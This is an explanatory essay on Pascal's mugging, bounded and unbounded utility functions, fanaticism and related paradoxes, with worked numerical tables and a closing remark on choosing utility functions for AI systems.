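*Pascal's Mugging*, a 2009 dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, replaces the threat with an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its value the next day. Pascal thinks the man has a one in a thousand chance of keeping his promise, so the mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times. Pascal still refuses, because he doubts the man has that much money.

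Ordinary promises become harder to believe as the number promised grows. The mugger avoids this problem by claiming to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. Pascal values happy days in proportion to their number, and the contents of his wallet are worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days. The expected gain is 10^18 × 10^-16 = 100 happy days, which is more than the one day his wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over.

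Paying could also cause the disaster, but with finite stakes this cancels the risk of refusing only if the two chances are exactly equal. If refusing the stranger makes the deaths of 3^^^^3 people more likely by even one part in 10^1000, the expected number of extra deaths is still practically 3^^^^3. Cancellation is a good objection to Pascal's original wager, where the stakes are infinite, since for every god who rewards believers there could be another who rewards atheists.

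Another reply is that people who give in to such threats will receive more of them. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a 2025 post that defends bounded utility, makes this point. This is a good reason not to pay muggers, but it doesn't help with tiny chances of vast harm when nobody is making a threat. For example, a reader of Yudkowsky's original post imagined that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause enormous suffering in some world outside our own.

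### Why doesn't Occam's razor help?

A preference for simple explanations might not make the stranger's story improbable enough to ignore. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, gives a hypothesis a starting probability of about 2^-L, where L is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that expresses it, so each extra bit halves the probability.

In *Pascal's Mugging*, the 2007 post that named the problem, Yudkowsky explained why this fails. A program that describes a world with magic powers outside our own must be long, so the story starts with a very low probability. But making the number of victims vastly larger then takes very few extra bits. The table assumes that each extra caret adds eight bits.

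| Victims | Probability relative to the first row | Victims × relative probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3^3 = 27 | 1 | 27 |
| 3^^3, or about 7.6 trillion | 1 in 256 | about 30 billion |
| 3^^^3 | 1 in 65,536 | practically 3^^^3 |
| 3^^^^3 | about 1 in 17 million | practically 3^^^^3 |

The low probability of magic multiplies every row by the same amount. As Yudkowsky pointed out, this makes no practical difference to the last row, even if the probability has as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters.

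The mathematician Peter de Blanc found a more general problem. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc 2018, first appeared in 2007) models the world as an unknown machine. A person enters a whole number representing her action, and the machine returns a whole number representing the result. She has tried only finitely many inputs.

The theorem makes three main assumptions about an agent who tries inputs and observes the results. First, she gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits the results so far. Second, as she goes down a list of all possible programs, these probabilities shrink no faster than some computable function. Third, her utility function is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least that of some unbounded computable function. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every input she hasn't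 tried is undefined.

To prove this, de Blanc takes an untried input and considers the largest output that any of the first *x* programs gives for it. Some short programs produce enormous numbers, so this maximum overtakes every computable function infinitely often, including the one that limits how fast the probabilities shrink. De Blanc uses the maximum to construct infinitely many hypotheses, each with a utility whose absolute value is at least one divided by its probability. Each hypothesis changes the expected utility sum by at least 1, so the sum does not converge.

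Paying, refusing and making lunch all have an undefined expected utility, so she can't use the model to choose between them, and it doesn't imply that she should pay the mugger. Bounded utility functions avoid this problem, and de Blanc concludes that, under his assumptions about probability, a computable utility function gives well-defined expected utilities only if it is bounded.

Someone could instead reject the assumptions about probability. A reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* imagined valuing each planet at 1 unit and assigning a probability of 2^-n to the universe having exactly *n* planets. This utility function is unbounded, but its expected value is only 2. The post's author replied that penalising large numbers so heavily would require very strange beliefs. Under these beliefs, the chance of even a thousand planets is about one in 10^301.

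### How does a bound stop the mugger?

Suppose losing five dollars lowers someone's utility by 1 unit, and the best and worst possible outcomes are C units apart. If the probability that paying makes a difference is *p*, then her expected gain from paying is at most p × C. She refuses whenever *p* is below 1/C, whatever number the stranger names. Without a bound, the stranger can name a number large enough to make her pay for any *p* above zero.

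The table shows how this works if *p* is 10^-16, as it was for Pascal.

| Distance between best and worst outcomes (C) | Most she could gain on average by paying | Can a large enough number persuade her? |
|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 0.000001 | No |
| 10^15 | 0.1 | No |
| 10^17 | 10 | Yes |
| 10^19 | 1,000 | Yes |

The last row describes someone who follows the saturating model with a K of ten trillion and considers one death a million times as bad as losing five dollars. This K made 3^^^3 dust specks less bad than torture, but it doesn't protect her from this mugger, who only has to threaten slightly more than ten billion people. At that number, the linear and saturating models almost agree.

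A bound also limits how much a mugger can take, but the limit is still above zero. A reader of *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a post about the mugging, pointed out that some amount is worth paying at any probability. If C is 10^19 and *p* is 10^-21, paying is worth at most a hundredth of a unit, or about five cents.

A bounded utility function therefore solves Pascal's mugging only if the bound is low enough or the person being mugged is confident enough that the stranger is lying. Its main advantage is that the stranger can't overcome her doubts just by naming a larger number.

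### Where should the bound be?

*Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism* objects that any choice of where concern for others should level off seems somewhat arbitrary. A reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* raised the related problem that a bound low enough to affect real decisions looks like scope insensitivity, while an extremely high one makes no practical difference. The author preferred a bound far above what humanity is likely to achieve even in a very good future, but not wildly higher.

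C describes a choice, so it isn't arbitrary in the way that the zero point of a utility function is. If someone would give up five dollars for a one in 10^15 chance of replacing the worst possible outcome with the best, but not for any smaller chance, then C is 10^15. But few people know the smallest chance they would accept. Someone who picks 10^15 because it gives the right answer about muggers has adjusted her preferences to suit the theory.

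Yudkowsky objected to this solution, saying that "the utility function is not up for grabs." If a man wants to live longer however long he has already lived, the trouble this causes for decision theory doesn't give him a reason to want less life. By the same principle, people whose preferences really do level off have no reason to change them. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* describes an attempt to imagine better and better utopias, in which each improvement seemed to matter less, as if their value were approaching a limit.

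Someone whose utility was close to the ceiling would take almost no risk to improve her situation further. The reader who made the point about scope insensitivity also worried that she would suffer a "utility death", in which she hardly cared about anything new. Utility describes choices, so her reluctance to take risks doesn't mean that she would feel bored.

### What does a bound cost?

Yudkowsky considered *The Lifespan Dilemma* harder than the dust-speck question. He based it on an argument by Wei Dai against unbounded utility. Suppose you have an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years, and will otherwise die within an hour. For a penny, an all-powerful being called Omega offers to increase the lifespan you would have if you survive to 10^(10^(10^10)) years. Accepting also multiplies your chance of survival by 0.999999, which lowers it to 79.99992%.

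This looks like an excellent deal. Even if you value only the logarithm of your lifespan, that value rises from ten billion to 10^(10 billion). Omega then keeps making the same kind of offer, now for free. After you accept about 2.3 billion of these offers, your chance of surviving the next hour is 10^-1000, and your lifespan if you survive is a tower of 2,302,360,800 tens. If you then pay Omega another penny to restore your original 80% chance, you are back where you started but have spent two cents.

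The problem also arises with numbers far smaller than 3^^^3. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a series of trades, each of which makes a happy life ten times as long but multiplies the chance of getting it by 0.999. After some 50,000 trades, the chance is below one in 10^21, although stopping early would have given a more than 99% chance of ten billion years.

An unbounded function doesn't necessarily favour accepting all of Omega's offers. Suppose your utility is the number of tens in the tower, which starts at three and rises by one with each offer. After about a million offers, one more ten is worth less than the extra risk, so you stop with a survival chance of about 29%. But Omega could then offer a larger increase. Dai argued that, for any unbounded function of lifespan, some lifespan is long enough that even a one in 3^^^3 chance of it is better than the original 80% chance.

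Someone with a bounded utility function must eventually refuse an offer, and may refuse the first one. Suppose she applies the saturating model to years of life, with a K of 10^100 years. Her original lifespan already gives her so close to the maximum utility that she would refuse to exponentiate it even if this lowered her chance of survival by only one part in 10^1000.

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, showed that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. A timid theory permits someone to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory, such as Temkin's, allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.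 In Omega's case, a reckless person accepts every offer and a timid person refuses at least one. Someone with non-transitive preferences can approve of each trade but still prefer the starting point to the end.

A bounded utility function leads to timid choices. Suppose the world will contain 10^30 happy lives, and a planner applies the saturating model to that total, with K = 10^13. She would refuse to double the number of happy lives if doing so carried more than about a 5 × 10^-18 risk of losing them all.

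Her choices can also depend on things she can't affect. In the earlier epidemic, a ministry could save 2 million people for certain or take a 40% chance of saving 6 million. When we applied the saturating model only to the people saved, the gamble was better if K was above 18 million. If the model instead covers everyone who ever lives a happy life, and *b* such people have already lived, the value of adding *x* more is proportional to

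x / (x + K + b).

Past lives therefore have the same effect as a larger K. If K is 10 million, the ministry should choose the certain option if 7 million happy people lived in the past, but the gamble if 9 million did. It might need to find out how many people lived in ancient Egypt before choosing a treatment. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection, and *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) raises it against bounded functions. The linear model avoids the objection because past lives add the same amount to both options.

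In the discussion *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, one participant gave a similar example with another bounded function, and a second replied, "So much the worse for that utility function." But the objection matters mainly when the stakes are large compared with K. If K is ten trillion, a few million past lives make no difference to the decision about the epidemic.

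A bounded function for society can also conflict with what everyone in it wants. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, showed that bounded theories can recommend a prospect that is better for nobody and worse for some people if they also assume that an outcome's value depends on the sum of people's well-being. Suppose ten trillion people can either each have 1 unit of well-being for certain or share the result of a single coin toss that gives every one of them 2.1 units or nothing. Each person prefers the coin toss, which is worth 1.05 units on average. But if the planner applies the saturating model to total well-being, with a K of ten trillion, the certain option is worth half of the maximum and the coin toss only about a third, so she would choose the certain option against everyone's preference.

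### What does it cost to have no bound?

Paul Christiano showed that unbounded preferences can lead to a contradiction even if we don't assume a utility function. Let X0 be an ordinary outcome, and let X1, X2, X4, X8 and so on be outcomes that are each better than the last. The proof needs three assumptions.

In this proof, "unbounded utilities" means that there is an endless series of outcomes, X1, X2, X4 and so on, each more than twice as good as the last, measured from a baseline X0. You would therefore prefer a coin toss between X0 and X2 to getting X1 for certain, a coin toss between X0 and X4 to getting X2 for certain, and so on. You would also prefer a coin toss between X0 and X1 to getting X0 for certain. Dominance means that a gamble gets better if you replace each of its prizes with something better. Antisymmetry means that two gambles can't each be better than the other, so no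 gamble can be better than itself.

A gamble G gives a 1/2 chance of X0, a 1/4 chance of X1, a 1/8 chance of X2, a 1/16 chance of X4, and so on. We replace each prize with a coin toss that you prefer to it.

| Chance of the prize | Original prize | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | X0 | Coin toss between X0 and X1 |
| 1/4 | X1 | Coin toss between X0 and X2 |
| 1/8 | X2 | Coin toss between X0 and X4 |
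| 1/16 | X4 | Coin toss between X0 and X8 |
| ... | ... | ... |

Every replacement is an improvement, so by Dominance the new gamble is better than G. In the new gamble, X1 comes up only in the first row, so its probability is half of 1/2, or 1/4. X2 has a probability of half of 1/4, or 1/8, and X4 has 1/16. X0 has 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ..., which adds up to 1/2. These are the same probabilities as in G, so the new gamble is G itself. G is therefore better than G, which contradicts Antisymmetry.

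A bounded function avoids the contradiction because outcomes can't keep becoming twice as good forever.

The philosopher Vann McGee argued that people with unbounded utilities are also open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* treats this as a compelling but incomplete case for a bound. In the following version, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the prizes are in units of utility.

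| First tails | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 2 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 3 | 0 | +12 | −13 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 4 | 0 | 0 | +39 | −40 | −1 |

The bets continue in the same way, and each has a positive expected value. Bet 1, for example, has a 1/2 chance of losing 1 and a 1/4 chance of winning 3, so it gains 1/4 on average. But someone who accepts all of them loses exactly 1 unit, no matter when the first tails appears.

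The loss is certain only if she takes infinitely many bets. If she stops after three, she wins 39 units when the first tails comes on the fourth toss. McGee conceded that people never face infinitely many bets, but thought it would be surprising if rationality depended on that.

The reader who worried about "utility death" compared the Dutch book to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − 5 + ..., which seems to add up to plus or minus infinity depending on how the terms are grouped. Mathematicians accept that some series have no sum, rather than concluding that there must be a largest whole number. Similarly, someone could keep her unbounded utilities and accept that some gambles have no defined value.

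### Can someone rule out the troublesome gambles?

Savage's theory, which derives both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences, implies that utility is bounded, although he didn't realise this at first. If utility were unbounded, his axioms would allow gambles with infinite expected utility, which lead to contradictions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow unbounded utility functions if the axioms apply only to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. If they also apply to gambles with infinitely many, the continuity axiom rules out unbounded utility functions, just as it ruled out an infinite value for heaven.

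*Utility need not be bounded* argues that the axioms are at fault and proposes a revised version of Savage's system that permits unbounded utilities. The revised system gives infinitely valuable gambles a lesser status and excludes gambles with no well-defined value. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory, which also derives probabilities and utilities from preferences, permits unbounded utility too, because it doesn't let a theorist construct gambles at will.

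In the discussion, a reader objected that people can give some probability to the excluded gambles and have preferences about them. For example, a stranger might claim to be God and offer such a gamble for $1,000. The author gave essentially no credence to the offer and preferred to say that it falls outside the theory. The reader compared this to claiming that a voting system satisfies every condition of an impossibility theorem after excluding the elections in which it fails.

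Christiano also doubted that a person could restrict herself to finite gambles. A child may go on to face any of infinitely many possible decisions, even if each has only finitely many outcomes. The child's parents, whose choices affect all of these decisions, seem to face an infinite gamble. By de Blanc's theorem, someone who takes every computable hypothesis seriously also faces an infinite gamble whenever she does anything new. To rule out such gambles, she would have to change her beliefs as well as her decision theory. Christiano thought that someone committed to unbounded utilities should perhaps stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty at all.

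### Could the probability be low enough?

A leverage penalty lowers the prior probability that one person can affect many others, without changing the utility function. Robin Hanson first proposed it in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, according to the encyclopedia article *Pascal's Mugging*. If one person decides the fate of 3^^^^3 others, only about one in 3^^^^3 people can be in that position, so before looking at any evidence, you should put the probability that you are that person at about 1 in 3^^^^3. Multiplying this probability by 3^^^^3 lives gives an expected stake of at most about one life, before allowing for how unlikely the magic is. The mugging then fails even under the linear model.

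Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could make someone dismiss a claim even when there was good evidence for it. In *Pascal's Muggle*, he used a smaller number, a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of 10^100. Suppose the stranger performs what looks like an obvious miracle. A reader of *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggested that nobody should be more than about 99.99999999% sure that their experience matches reality, since at least one of the world's roughly ten billion people is probably completely deluded. If so, seeing the miracle can make the stranger's story at most about ten billion times as likely. That is far too little to overcome a penalty of one in a googolplex, so no miracle could convince someone who applied the penalty.

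The penalty also doesn't clearly apply to Bostrom's mugger, who offers all the extra days to Pascal himself. Christiano pointed out that if a universe could contain 3^^^3 people for someone to save, it could also contain 3^^^3 people making similar everyday decisions, such as what to have for lunch. Those decisions would then have enormous stakes too.

Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses that require a lot of computation. This would stop the mugging, but it would also favour the theory that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, since simulating a backdrop takes less computation than simulating galaxies.

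A simpler option is to ignore very small probabilities. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests ignoring any event that you would expect to happen less than once in your life, given how often you could take the same kind of gamble. For example, suppose each gamble has a 10^-21 chance of creating 10^100 happy lives. If you took one every second for 60 years, or about 1.9 billion in total, the chance that none paid off would be 99.9999999998%.

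The author admitted that a threshold of one was probably too high, because by that standard it would not be worth wearing a seat belt. Readers found other problems. Suppose an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million risk of each of a million diseases. Someone who considers the diseases separately would ignore all of them, although she has about a 63% chance of getting at least one. The threshold also creates a sudden jump in behaviour. Someone who lives for 80 years would ignore a catastrophe that happens every 80.01 years but might devote her life to preventing one that happens every 79.99 years.

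A reader also proposed an inverse lottery, which offers tickets to 10,000 people. One ticket holder, chosen at random, must pay $20,000, and the others receive a dollar each. If everyone ignores the one in 10,000 risk, they all take a ticket, and the organiser makes $10,001. More elaborate ways of ignoring small probabilities avoid some of these problems, but Kosonen argues that people who use them can still fall for money pumps, which are sequences of trades that lead to a sure loss.

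Kosonen also uses a story about Satan to show why ignoring tiny probabilities is tempting. Every fifty years, Satan offers to toss a coin. If it lands heads, he creates a thousand googolplex happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain until his next visit. The coin is so biased that, even if humanity accepts all 20 million offers, the chance of ever getting heads is one in a googolplex. People who maximise expected utility with a linear utility function accept every time, and almost certainly suffer for a billion years. This is a counterexample to one common argument for maximising expected utility, which is that it almost always works out best in the long run.

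### What if she has misjudged the odds?

Nobody can reliably tell a probability of 10^-16 from one of 10^-19, yet this difference can decide whether the mugger's offer is worth taking. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue to examine what Pascal should do about errors in estimating such small probabilities. Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him to plan his response before he meets the next mugger.

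Suppose half of all muggers have a 10^-16 chance of being honest and the other half have a 10^-20 chance. Pascal can't tell them apart and guesses at random, so the average chance is about 5 × 10^-17 whichever way he guesses. Each mugger asks for Pascal's estimate *p* and offers him 1.5/p happy days for his wallet, which seems to Pascal like an expected gain of 50%. If he guesses 10^-16, the offer is worth only about 0.75 days on average, so he should plan to refuse. But if he guesses 10^-20, the mugger has to offer 10,000 times as many days, and the offer is worth about 7,500 days on average. Pascal should therefore refuse the muggers who seem more honest and accept the ones who seem less honest.

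In a more realistic example, Pascal's estimates contain some information. His starting beliefs about a mugger's chance of being honest form a bell curve centred on 10^-16, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. His estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Russell reports that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10^-12 by about 225, so he should refuse an offer that seems to return 100 times the wallet's value but accept one that seems to return 1,000 times.

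The figure of 225 seems to be a mistake. Expected utility depends on the average true probability, not the most likely one. Given an estimate of 10^-12, the most likely value under these assumptions is about 10^-14.8, which would justify an even larger correction, but a small chance that the true probability is much higher raises the average to about 2.6 × 10^-12. Pascal should therefore accept both offers. He should divide an estimate of 10^-10 by about 9, not by about 5,000 as Russell does. Allowing for errors protects him even less than Russell suggests. Russell's main conclusion still holds, since any finite correction leaves some offer large enough to accept.

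Pascal could also be wrong about his utilities. Suppose he is 99% confident that the saturating model describes his values and gives the linear model a 1% chance. If he averages the two models by probability, the harm of *n* deaths is at least 0.01 × s × n, which has no upper limit, so the stranger can exploit him again. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues more generally that fanaticism determines what people should do when they are unsure which view of risk is right.

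To take this average, she has to put both models on a common scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides no common unit for two utility functions, though it seems natural to give one death the same value in each. She could instead use only the model she finds more convincing.

### Should anyone accept fanaticism?

Fanaticism is the view that any sure good is worth less than a chance of some sufficiently great good, however small the chance. An unbounded utility function implies fanaticism, and philosophers disagree about whether this is a reason to reject such functions.

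Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* (2024) calls fanaticism extremely counterintuitive and defends a more moderate view against recent arguments. Birnbaum's *Against being fanatical* (2025) also rejects fanaticism, using a formal account of how people build moral theories. *Why I'm a fanatic* argues that bounded utility and ignoring small risks have worse consequences than fanaticism, such as indifference to massive gains. It attributes the strange results about infinite gambles to the mathematics of infinity, and notes that intuitions about tiny probabilities are unreliable.

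This defence works better for the Lifespan Dilemma than for Christiano's proof. Nobody has an intuitive grasp of a 10^-1000 chance, so the feeling that you should stop trading might be wrong. Christiano's proof derives a contradiction from the unbounded preferences themselves, without relying on that feeling, so a fanatic has to give up Dominance or exclude some gambles. Someone with bounded preferences avoids the contradiction but has to accept timidity. Kosonen concludes that any consistent view must violate some compelling principle of rationality.

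The same disagreement affects what kind of utility function to give an artificial intelligence. In 2007, Yudkowsky mainly worried that a machine would follow its code without noticing that the result was absurd, so a tiny chance of saving 3^^^^3 lives could outweigh everything on Earth in its decisions. A bound would limit this, but he had also objected to giving a machine a bounded function if its builders' own values were unbounded. One reader feared that a bounded machine might decide it had already achieved 99.999% of the possible utility and see no point in helping people live longer, even if the universe turned out to be much larger than anyone had thought. *Bounding the Long Tail* proposes that designers make machines ignore outcomes below a set probability, so that nobody can exploit them with such gambles. But as with the million diseases, a machine's decisions could then depend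 on whether it considered risks separately or together.
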